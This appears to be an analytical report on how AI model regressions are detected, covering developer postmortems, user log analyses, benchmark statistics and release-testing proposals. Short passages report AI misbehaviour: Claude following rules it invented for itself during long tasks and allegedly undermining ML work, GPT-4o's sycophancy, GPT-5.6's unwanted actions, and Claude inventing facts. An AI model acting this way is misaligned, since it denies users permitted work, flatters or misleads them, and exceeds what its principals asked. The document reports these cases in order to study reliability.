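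Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding benchmark usually grades the finished program, so an agent that writes a syntax error and then corrects it still passes, even though a user watching the session would see the error and wait for the correction.

Anthropic's privacy rules also made the investigation harder. Engineers have limited access to users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but the engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers people were describing. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

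Tests can also miss a fault because their conditions differ from real use. The bug that erased Claude's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, whereas a typical benchmark starts a fresh session for each task and never pauses. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Engineers later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code along with the related code it depended on, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

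Better tests would not have prevented every fault, because in three cases the developer already had a warning and had to decide whether it was serious enough to delay or change the release. Anthropic knew that medium effort produced slightly worse results but misjudged how much users would mind. OpenAI knew that its testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and it had its own figures on GPT-5.6's unwanted actions.

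### Whether the checks promised in 2025 could have caught the faults of 2026

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and to develop tests that better distinguish working from broken software. These were sensible responses to faults in the serving software. Test requests sent through the same router as customers' requests would have had a good chance of catching the misrouting at its peak.

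The tests are less suited to the faults of 2026. If they sent requests directly to the API, they would have passed throughout March and April, because the API was working normally. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had been able to confirm this immediately. That may mean its monitoring of the serving software had improved since the previous summer, but the company did not specify in either report which checks were running by then.

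Running the checks through the public version of Claude Code would probably have shown the lower scores at medium effort, which Anthropic already knew about. The checks would have missed the reasoning bug unless at least one test left a session idle for over an hour and then continued it for several turns. Even then, they might have missed it, because the display change hid the bug in most sessions.

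The length instruction was easier to catch, but only with the right evaluations and enough runs. If a 3% drop means a fall from 80% to 77%, a tester would need up to about 2,900 independent answers under each set of instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 500 answers a day for each set, that takes about six days, and the instruction was live for four. A live check could have confirmed the damage but probably wouldn't have prevented much of it, so it would have been better to run the broader evaluation before release.

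Anthropic's promises of April 2026 address these causes more directly. They include running a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions and having more staff use the exact version customers get. OpenAI had moved its staff to the customer version of Codex six months earlier, but only until it finished its investigation.

### What the reports leave out

Companies choose which faults to write about, usually after public complaints. Anthropic said in 2025 that it doesn't normally share so much technical detail. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* recounts that OpenAI published its goblin report after Wired wrote about an instruction in Codex never to mention the creatures unless they were relevant. Companies may never report a fault that nobody notices or that only a few customers can prove.

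Developers' first accounts of a quality drop are often incomplete. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported two resolved faults to customers, one of which had begun five weeks earlier. Three days later, the company added that the second fault had also affected Opus 3, and its final report described three faults. Willison had called OpenAI's first explanation of the sycophancy problem "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's second explanation to a good report on a service outage.

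A thorough investigation can still miss something. OpenAI's team tested every version of the Codex software from 0.40 onwards and found no regression. But *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the user johnzfitch, describes a fault in version 0.43 that stopped some programs from finding their fast mathematical libraries. OpenAI did not fix the fault until January 2026.

The reports also have strengths as evidence. OpenAI admitted overriding its testers, and Anthropic disclosed that nearly a third of its Claude Code users had received misrouted answers. Companies have little reason to invent such admissions. Many details, such as version numbers and dates, are specific enough for customers to compare with their own records.

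Customers can't work out how much their own applications were affected, because Anthropic published the share of misrouted requests but not how often those requests failed. Even a small effect would matter to a customer who needs 99.9% of requests to succeed. If misrouting added one percentage point to a request's chance of failure, that customer's failure rate in the worst hour would have risen from 0.1% to 0.26%.

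Published reports don't show how often such faults occur, because a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results will appear to have more faults than one that does neither. The companies' status pages don't solve this. They mostly record failed requests, which a server can count automatically, and a request that returns a bad answer looks like a successful one. For example, Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an outage on 16 June in which about 10% of requests to some models failed. The company posted its first notice six minutes after the outage began.

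The labels on these pages can also mislead. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) is about failed requests, despite its title. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) gave no cause, so customers couldn't tell whether the model was giving worse answers or failing to answer.

Developers' reports are weakest as evidence of a company's intentions. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models," in the same report that described its decision to change the effort setting, accepting slightly lower intelligence for shorter waits. The statement is consistent with that decision only if the setting doesn't count as part of the model.

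Two months later, the company did limit a model deliberately. At its launch in June, Fable 5 gave weaker answers to some requests about developing AI, or passed them to a less capable model, without telling the user. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restrictions visible. The restrictions were meant to limit what people could do with the model, not to save money or cope with demand. But an affected researcher would still have received worse answers without explanation, as with a fault.

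That episode made a later denial by an Anthropic employee harder to believe. In November 2026, after users accused Claude of deliberately damaging their machine-learning projects, Edwin Arbus posted that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports that he attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, saying Claude kept following rules it had made up for itself during long tasks. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the company had still not issued an official statement by 28 November.

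## User complaints and measurements from outside the developer

Users noticed most of the faults described in the developers' reports before the developers did, so complaints carry some information. It is hard to say how much, because a company may publish a report when it confirms a fault but seldom does when it investigates a wave of complaints and finds nothing.

Users also judge a model against their expectations, so complaints can increase because the model changed or because expectations did. According to *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, talk of declining performance became 9.3 percentage points more common around the release of GPT-5. Disappointment with the hype rose by 8.8 points and frustration about removed features by 6.8. Disappointment with the hype may reflect only unmet expectations, but a removed feature is a real loss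 to its users even if the new model is better on average.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether people's standards rise over time. They used votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where visitors who don't prefer either model's answer can call a tie or say that both are bad. They kept only votes on pairs of models that couldn't change, each either a dated snapshot or a model with published weights. That left 1,260,967 votes on 106 models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

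For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each period, mid-2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The researchers assume that a visitor rejects both answers when even the better one falls short of a personal threshold r:

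both are bad if max(q₁, q₂) < r

Here q₁ and q₂ are the quality of the two answers as the visitor perceives it. With the models fixed, rejections can increase because visitors become pickier, meaning that r rises or that they look more closely and notice more flaws. The answers could also get worse for reasons such as harder questions, changes in the serving software or a redesigned page, or the mix of visitors could change. Chen and colleagues tested these explanations one at a time.

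| Alternative explanation | Votes or adjustment used to test it | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Adjusted for language, type of content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Different questions | Easy, single-message questions in English | 1.30 |
| Changes in serving | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 |
| Changes in serving | Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
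| Changes to the page | Trends between one page change and the next | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Different visitors | The same visitor over time | 1.90 |
| Different visitors | The same visitor judging the same pair | 2.30 |

Visitors who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month. They apparently brought higher standards, perhaps from using better models elsewhere. Encountering a strong model in one contest didn't make a visitor harsher in the next.

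When visitors did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. This share would have drifted towards half if visitors had become careless, and a model that got worse would have won less often against the other model in its pair. The evidence is weaker for 2023, when there were few votes and the stronger model's share dropped by up to 9.4 points before partly recovering.

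Seventeen of the eighteen models with enough votes to study separately also had a significant rise in rejections. For each model, the researchers then estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that tracks user ratings could make the same correction by keeping a few old, unchanged models in its surveys as a reference.

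A shared trend doesn't prove that the visitors caused it. If people asked questions that were harder for every model, the correction would remove that effect too. The log can't show whether this happened, because it contains no questions or answers, only tags such as "complexity" that a language model assigned. For questions that many visitors repeated, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but there were too few votes to distinguish it from zero. Each "visitor" in the log is also a network address, which several people may share.

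The paper's data do not fully support its title. The researchers excluded every model that might have changed, so they can show that people become harsher toward a model that has not changed, but they cannot show that the products people complained about stayed the same. The data also end in August 2024 and cover votes on answers in a chat window, whereas many of the later complaints concern coding agents that work for half an hour at a time.

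Timing can help separate the two causes. A rise of 1.71 points a month is about 0.4 points a week, too slow to explain a surge of complaints within days of an update. The surge in complaints about Claude Code in March 2026, for example, followed a cut in its default effort. Timing is less useful just after a launch, when expectations can rise suddenly.

### One user's logs from Claude Code

That surge included an unusually detailed complaint from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AI at the chipmaker AMD. On 2 April 2026, she wrote on GitHub that nobody could trust Claude Code with complex engineering any more. VentureBeat (2026) reports that she supported this with an analysis of 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning.

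TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* (2026) describes this as AMD's analysis, but the logs may come from a single person. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, GitHub user benvanik (2026) reported the same counts and said that Claude had written the text from his own data.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
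|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Times the user interrupted, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

Software recorded these events as they happened, so the figures don't depend on anyone's memory. But they measure how the agent worked, not the quality of the finished code.

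According to the analysis, the cause was a cut in reasoning. In early March, Claude Code gradually stopped showing users the model's reasoning, but each block of reasoning still carried a "signature", a data field whose length had closely followed the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.971). benvanik's text uses the signatures to estimate that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month and 600 after mid-March. The figure in a viral post that called Claude "67%" dumber seems to come from this estimate, since 720 is 67% less than 2,200. The estimate covers the amount of reasoning and doesn't measure quality.

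Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo for her work but disputed her main conclusion. According to VentureBeat, he replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and pointed instead to two other changes. On 9 February, Opus 4.6 had begun using what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how much it reasons at each step. In early March, the default effort had dropped to medium.

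The dates suggest both sides were partly right. Anthropic later confirmed three faults in Claude Code, but none of them began before 4 March, and by then the agent was already reading only about three files per edit. Those faults therefore can't explain most of the decline in the table. Adaptive thinking could, because it started just before estimated reasoning dropped.

A little direct evidence supports this. On the forum Hacker News, bcherny, evidently Cherny himself, described five transcripts from a user who had set effort to high. Claude hadn't reasoned at all in the steps where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service, while the steps with deep reasoning were correct. The sample is small and was chosen by an unhappy user, but it links missing reasoning to mistakes.

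The way benvanik worked also changed in the same weeks. The percentages in his tables imply roughly 16,000 tool calls in the first period and 97,000 in the last, about five times as many per day. He had gone from running at most three sessions at once to sometimes running ten or more, across ten projects. Someone who supervises that many agents gives each one less guidance, and new projects may need different work. Opus 4.6 also came out only in February, so at least the first two days of the baseline used an older model.

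One of the most quoted figures is particularly weak evidence. A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" triggered 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and never before that. But benvanik wrote the script because Claude had started using these phrases, so the earlier count may be zero only because nothing was counting them.

The text also reports a test of a popular theory that Claude reasons less during American working hours. After 8 March, the estimates were 18% lower outside those hours, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The text attributes this pattern to heavy internet use in the evening. However, when 24 hours are compared, some will always look bad by chance, and the most striking figure, for 1 a.m., is based on only 13 blocks.

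The logs are good evidence that Claude Code worked differently for this user in March than in early February, but much weaker evidence of how much of the difference Anthropic caused. Replaying a few dozen saved tasks with adaptive thinking on and off would have been better evidence of the cause than all 234,760 tool calls.

### Motives and a mistaken benchmark comparison

Many users believed that Anthropic was saving computing power. Fortune (2026) describes online speculation about the company's ability to serve its newest customers. Users had some reason to wonder, because on 26 March Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours, citing demand. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied any link between the effort setting and a shortage of computing power. Logs like Laurenzo's can't show why Anthropic chose a setting, because it looks the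 same to a customer whatever the reason.

Users can still detect a changed setting from logs. Another user analysed nearly 120,000 requests and concluded that in early March Claude Code had started keeping temporary copies of conversations for five minutes instead of an hour, which made long sessions use up their limits faster. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic confirmed making the change on 6 March but disputed that it was a regression. A copy kept for an hour costs more to create and saves money only if the user returns to it often enough.

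The most widely shared benchmark result of that spring was less reliable. On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and from second place to tenth, and called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" it. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, noticed that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the model's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that change came from a single answer.

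With six tasks graded as right or wrong, one task is worth 16.7 points, more than the whole 15-point drop. If the first run had only six tasks, its score on them should be the published 83.3%, not the 87.6% Calcraft gives, and VentureBeat doesn't explain the difference. His main objection holds either way, because a change in the test isn't evidence of a change in the model.

### Polls and experiments by users

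Polls are even weaker evidence. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, reports on two polls about Gemini by the technology magazine Android Authority in 2026. More than 1,200 readers voted in one poll, and over 60% thought Gemini had got worse in recent months. Nearly a fifth had noticed no decline, 14.6% couldn't tell, and 5.6% didn't use it. These shares add up to about 100%, so either the poll had no separate answer for people who thought Gemini had improved, or hardly anyone chose it.

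In the other poll, about 42% called Gemini a step back from Google Assistant, which it is replacing on phones, and 13% called it a clear improvement. Readers complained about timers, phone calls and navigation by voice. The poll compared two different products, so it is weak evidence about whether Gemini itself declined, but it supports the idea that a model can do well on hard tasks and badly on routine ones.

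Readers chose whether to vote, and people with a grievance have more reason to. If dissatisfied readers were four times as likely to vote as the rest, a true dissatisfaction rate of 30% would appear in the poll as about 63%, even with a larger number of votes.

Gemini users may also be judging different models under one name. Google says the app can choose a model based on how demanding a request is, and that subscribers who reach certain limits may continue with a less capable one. A heavy user could therefore get worse answers in the evening than in the morning, even if no model has been updated.

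A user can learn far more by changing one thing at a time. *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes how a programmer's long coding tasks began to hit an output limit after an update to his coding software. The problem disappeared when he went back to the older version, returned when he updated again, and disappeared when he downgraded once more. He used the same model and the same requests each time. Nobody else seems to have checked his account, but the method is sound, because the problem would have had to come or go by coincidence three times in a row.

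John Zachary Fitch, who posts as johnzfitch, used a similar method to find the fault in Codex that OpenAI's investigation had missed. Many programs use shared libraries for fast calculations and locate them through settings called environment variables. Fitch printed these variables in his own terminal and again inside Codex, where they were empty. A security routine had deleted them before the main program and its diagnostic tools started. The programs that Codex launched then used slower libraries without giving an error message.

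In Fitch's test, a calculation that took 0.24 seconds with the variables in place took 2.71 seconds without them, about 11 times as long. Fitch also claims slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics chips, but gives no timings for these.

He says the faulty routine shipped on 1 October 2025, he filed GitHub issue 8945 on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. He quotes a thank-you in the release notes for version 0.80.0 for "the detailed investigation and write-up" in that issue. This supports his claim to have found a real fault, but not his claims about how much harm it did. The fault slowed certain users' tools but didn't affect the model, and it can't explain complaints from before October.

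### How many runs it takes to detect a drop

Most faults don't leave an empty variable behind, so an outsider has to find them in the success rate. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks and a fault lowers this to 77%. A tester compares n runs from before the fault with n from after it. If the runs are independent and the drop has to reach 2.8 standard errors, as in Kaplan's test,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

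Detecting a drop from 80% to 77% would take 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 runs on each side of the comparison. At GPT-6 Astra's $3.26 per task, each side would cost about $9,500.

Running the same tasks before and after usually reduces the number, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Let d be the share of tasks whose result differs between the two runs, in either direction. The number of tasks is then

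n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Drop from 80% to | Independent runs per side | Same tasks, if 15% of results differ |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 25,600 | 11,800 |
| 77% | 2,900 | 1,300 |
| 75% | 1,100 | 460 |
| 70% | 290 | 110 |

Pairing saves more when a model is consistent, so consistent models are easier to monitor as well as to use. GPT-6 Astra got the same result every time on about three-quarters of the Thinkingbox tasks, so its results would differ between two runs on at most 13% of tasks. If a model instead had the same 80% chance of passing each task, about a third of its results would differ and pairing would save nothing.

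Testers can also overcount their independent observations. Kaplan counts 30 questions, each asked in six wordings, as 30 observations rather than 180, because answers to the same question tend to agree. He cites Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40% to 60%. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate will have a rate of about 33%.

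### Daily trackers

A public tracker runs a fixed set of tasks on a model every day and plots the score, so users who had a bad week with the model can check whether its score also fell. If the tracker runs 50 tasks a day on a model with the consistency assumed in the last column of the table, the daily score would have a standard error of about 4 points. A 10-point drop would usually show up within a day. A 3-point drop would be too small to distinguish from noise in the daily plot. Even averaged over four days, the time Claude Code's harmful length instruction was live, it would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

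Anyone who watches the plot every day will also see drops that aren't real. A tracker that follows ten models and tests each day's score at the 5% level would report about 90 false declines a year. Requiring stronger evidence or several bad days in a row would reduce that number, but it would take longer to detect real faults.

A tracker also covers only the route it uses to reach the model, so one that tested the API would have missed the Claude Code faults of 2026. To narrow down the cause of a decline, a tracker could run the same tasks through two copies of Claude Code, the latest version and one that never updates. If only the latest version got worse, the cause would probably be in the harness. If both did, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as the serving software or a setting that the developer controls remotely.

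Even professional testers may not know which model they are measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how several organisations tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5 after its launch in June 2026. The model refused some of their test questions, and Anthropic's system passed others to the less capable Opus 4.8. A tracker that recorded only the name of the requested model would have mixed the two models' results.

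### Testing whether two services run the same model

Testing whether a model has changed is often easier than testing whether it has got worse, because the tester doesn't need hard tasks or a grader. The tester picks requests whose answers vary, such as "Name an animal", sends them many times to two services, or to one service on two dates, and compares the two sets of answers.

The tester first measures how different the piles are, for instance by how much more often two answers match within a pile than between piles. The tester then shuffles all the answers together, deals them into two new piles and measures the difference again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a difference chance alone produces. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two services probably don't behave identically.

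If one service answers "dog" 60% of the time and the other 50%, about 385 answers from each are enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. Each answer is a single word, while an agent task may take many minutes and cost several dollars.

For an open model, testers can use the published weights as a reference to check whether a company selling access runs them unaltered. For a closed model, the only references are answers saved earlier or the same model on another cloud service. Comparing cloud services could have helped expose Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025, which hardly affected Google's cloud.

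The test detects a difference in the answers but doesn't show what caused it or whether the new answers are better or worse. The cause could be new instructions, a different temperature or compressed weights. A test that asks for the names of animals also won't detect a fault that affects only long conversations or rare requests.

Some APIs also return the probability that the model gave to each token. A tester can then read the 60% and the 50% with one request to each service, instead of estimating them from hundreds of answers. Rounding and batch size change these probabilities slightly, so the tester first has to record how much they vary when the model has not changed. If "dog" normally stays within half a point of 60%, a reading of 57% is clear evidence of a change, though the change might only be a harmless move to new hardware.

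Tracking token probabilities can miss faults that occur after the model calculates them. Anthropic's token-selection fault of 2025 was of this kind, so the probabilities reported by an API would have looked normal while users got bad answers. Many APIs don't return probabilities, and chat apps generally don't show them.

Asking a model whether it has changed is no substitute for user reports or outside measurements. During the Claude Code dispute, an analyst quoted by Axios asked Claude whether Anthropic had downgraded it and received the answer that "real configuration changes" had reduced its reasoning. Kaplan points out that a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have changed. Claude's answer was partly right, but it may only have repeated what users were already writing online.

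## Proposals for routine reliability and regression tests

If developers and customers ran the same tests at every change, they could find many regressions before users do. Several of the proposals together form a routine that an ordinary software team could follow, though none is sufficient on its own.

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues ends with four general recommendations. Testers should run each task several times under varying conditions, use benchmarks that can generate new versions of a task, and repeat the tests as databases and tools change. Designers should optimise agents for reliability as well as capability. Companies should set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to live use. Finally, the requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. For example, a refund agent that only drafts decisions for a clerk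 could pass with a lower score than one that pays out the money.

### Written requirements and release gates

Chishti and colleagues turn similar principles into a procedure for customers. The customer writes a "production contract", a list of measurable things the model must do. The customer then sorts test requests into risk categories, runs each request several times and scores each category separately, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. A "compatibility gate" blocks the update if any category falls short of the contract. The customer can then rewrite its prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again.

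Their example is an assistant that writes code for databases and servers. More than 95% of its database programs must pass their tests, all its structured data must have the right format, and none of its code may violate the security rules. An airline could similarly require its refund agent to decide 99% of ordinary cases correctly and never skip the identity check.

Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose the thresholds in their trial by intuition. When answers vary, a threshold of 100% becomes more likely to reject the same model as the team tests more answers. If a new version formats 99.9% of its answers correctly, the gate would block it 10% of the time after 100 test answers, 63% of the time after 1,000 and 99% of the time after 5,000. A contract that allows ten failures in 5,000 answers works better. It would accept this model about 99% of the time, and a model that fails four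 times as often only about 1% of the time.

The contract also has to define what counts as a failure. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared three OpenAI models on an instruction-following test. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 points when the grader ignored small differences in format. A company whose software parses the answers would have had more failures after the update, even though a person reading them might have noticed nothing.

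Customers should test changes to the documents that the model searches, as well as new models and prompts. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that changes to these documents can alter a product's behaviour even if its code stays the same.

### Tests before a release

Before a release, the team runs the old and new versions on the same fixed set of ordinary requests. With ten runs per task, it could use the original wording five times and five paraphrases once each, much as the Princeton researchers did. The team can then calculate pass^5 from the five runs that use the original wording.

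That figure needs a margin of error. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, a report by a company that sells AI evaluation services, uses the bootstrap to calculate one. For a suite of 500 tasks, a program draws 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this 5,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the margin. The program draws whole tasks rather than individual runs because five runs of one task give less information about other tasks than single runs of five different tasks.

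The team also counts negative flips, after comparing the old version with itself to see how many chance alone produces.

Xu and Wu's experiment is good evidence that averages and single runs are not enough. They sent 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test that corrected for the large number of questions.

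| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
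| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the model reliably worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models often had mixed results, so a suite of routine requests would probably show fewer changes in either direction.

They then picked one run per version at random to see what a cheaper test would have found. Across these updates and a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, 175 answers went from right to wrong in the single runs. Only 87 of these were among the 202 reliable regressions identified in the full experiment, so the single runs missed more than half of the real regressions. The other 88 were not clear regressions, and in eight of those cases the new model was reliably better. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar problem with small open models, where single runs missed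 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions.

Even ten runs provide little information about any one task. If the old version succeeded ten times out of ten, the new one would have to fail at least five times for the difference to be significant on a standard test. With 500 tasks, some differences would be significant by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the usual 5% false-alarm level by 500, but then only a fall from ten successes to none would count as significant.

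The team can get around this by judging groups of similar tasks, as Ma and colleagues suggested for the toxicity filter. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates this grouping for agents that repair software. It groups tasks together if the old version works on them in similar ways and either solves most of them or fails most of them. After an update, it runs a few tasks from each group and checks the agent's logs for signs of trouble, such as jumping back and forth between stages of the work. It then ranks the groups by how likely they are to have regressed, so the team can test the most likely ones first. This ranking beat random order, which is a weak baseline, on every dataset and at every testing budget in the study.

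### A measure of changed decisions

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic for changes in what a system decides to do. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, their framework for weighing the value of a deployed system against its running costs and failures. For version t and the next version, t + 1, the drift is

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Suppose the old and new refund agents each approve 300 of 500 test requests, deny 150 and pass 50 to a person. If they treat 35 of the requests differently, D is 7% even though the totals are identical, and the airline's staff know which 35 decisions to read. Some of the changes may be improvements.

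Abbas and colleagues point out that D can't detect a change in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same, so they recommend scoring correctness as well. In one of Toloka's tests, an agent correctly worked out that a customer should get back $662, because a $35 fee was non-refundable, but then refunded $697. Another agent refunded the right amount. Both issued a refund, so D would record no difference.

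The formula also assumes that each version always makes the same decision on the same request. For the refund agent that approves a request on three attempts out of five, the decisions would differ in 48% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). As with negative flips, the team first has to measure how often the old version's decisions differ between runs on the same requests.

### The cost of 5,000 runs

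A suite of 500 tasks with ten runs each needs 5,000 runs per change. Xu and Wu's instruction-following requests to GPT-5.5 averaged 375 input tokens and 982 output tokens. Every, a technology publication, gives the model's price as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. One request therefore costs

(375 × $5 + 982 × $30) / 1,000,000 = $0.031

and 5,000 cost about $157. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and long agent tasks cost far more, as the average cost per task in Artificial Analysis' index shows.

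| Kind of task | Model | Cost per run | Cost of 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge question | GPT-5.5 | $0.019 | $95 |
| Instruction-following request | GPT-5.5 | $0.031 | $157 |
| Olympiad mathematics problem | GPT-5.5 | $0.113 | $567 |
| Average task in the index | Gemini 4 Argon | $1.99 | $9,950 |
| Average task in the index | GPT-6 Astra | $3.26 | $16,300 |

These figures cover one version. Rerunning the old version at the same time doubles them, but prevents a change in the serving software from being mistaken for a difference between models. Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and acknowledges that it can't rule out such a change.

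If 15% of results differ between two runs of the same version, 5,000 runs of each version are enough to detect a drop of about 1.5 points on these tasks 80% of the time. A test of that size could have detected the 3% drop from Claude Code's length instruction, provided the suite included the kind of task the instruction affected.

A team that edits its instructions every week would spend about $8,000 a year testing short requests on one version, but nearly $850,000 on agent tasks at GPT-6 Astra's average cost. It could instead run a small suite after each edit and the full suite only for a new model. Writing the tasks also costs money, since 500 tasks at half an hour each would take someone who knows the business 250 hours.

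### The first users and the rollback rule

Some faults appear only in real use, so a careful developer gives a new version to a small group of users first. After the Claude Code faults of 2026, Anthropic promised gradual releases for any change that might make the product less intelligent, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before the company extends it to more users.

Releasing a change to a small group of users first doesn't help much if the developer measures the wrong thing. Anthropic was already using such groups when it missed the serving faults of 2025, and OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. An airline that uses a model for customer service should track what happens to the cases, such as how many customers reopen them, as well as whether customers liked the conversation.

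The airline should write down its rollback rule before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. Suppose customers normally reopen 5% of refund cases, and the new version handles 1,000 randomly chosen cases a day. If the airline rolls back whenever customers reopen more than 7% of a day's cases, chance alone will trigger the rule on fewer than one day in 200. If the true rate rises to 8%, the rule will trigger on about 87% of days.

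The waiting period has to be long enough for failures to show up. A customer who never receives a promised refund may not complain until the next bank statement arrives, so a two-day wait would miss the problem. The airline also needs to save the old model name, instructions and effort setting together. If it returns to the old model but keeps the new instructions, customers will get an untested combination.

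### Tests of the live product

After the release, the team tests the live product continuously, as Anthropic promised to do in 2025. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The check is easy to run and can catch errors such as a Thai greeting in an English answer.

These tests should go through the same app, harness and default settings as customers' requests. The default reasoning effort is easy to overlook. According to Every, GPT-5.4 did no reasoning by default, while GPT-5.5 reasons at medium effort, so a customer who switches from one to the other without setting the effort changes both the model and the effort. Xu and Wu set every model to medium effort, which is right for comparing models but doesn't show how the switch affects that customer.

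Testing a model at higher effort isn't a safe substitute for testing it at the default. When Toloka raised GPT-5.6 Sol from medium to extra-high effort, the model used about 1,100 more reasoning tokens per run, but its success rate rose by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. The same change raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the family, by 2.5 points.

Live tests should also copy how people use the product over time, including long pauses like the ones that triggered Claude Code's reasoning bug.

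### Which proposals have caught a regression

Several of these methods have found regressions in experiments, but there is little public evidence that any of them has stopped a faulty release.

| Proposal or test | Regressions found | Reported to have stopped a live release |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton recommendations | Not tested as a release routine | No |
| Chishti and colleagues' gates | Format failures in a small manual trial | No |
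| RADE drift statistic | None: the paper has no experiment | No |
| Xu and Wu's repeated runs | Some in every comparison of versions | No |
| Toloka's business tasks | Lower success for GPT-5.6 than GPT-5.5 | No |
| Anthropic's broader evaluations | A 3% drop, after release | No |

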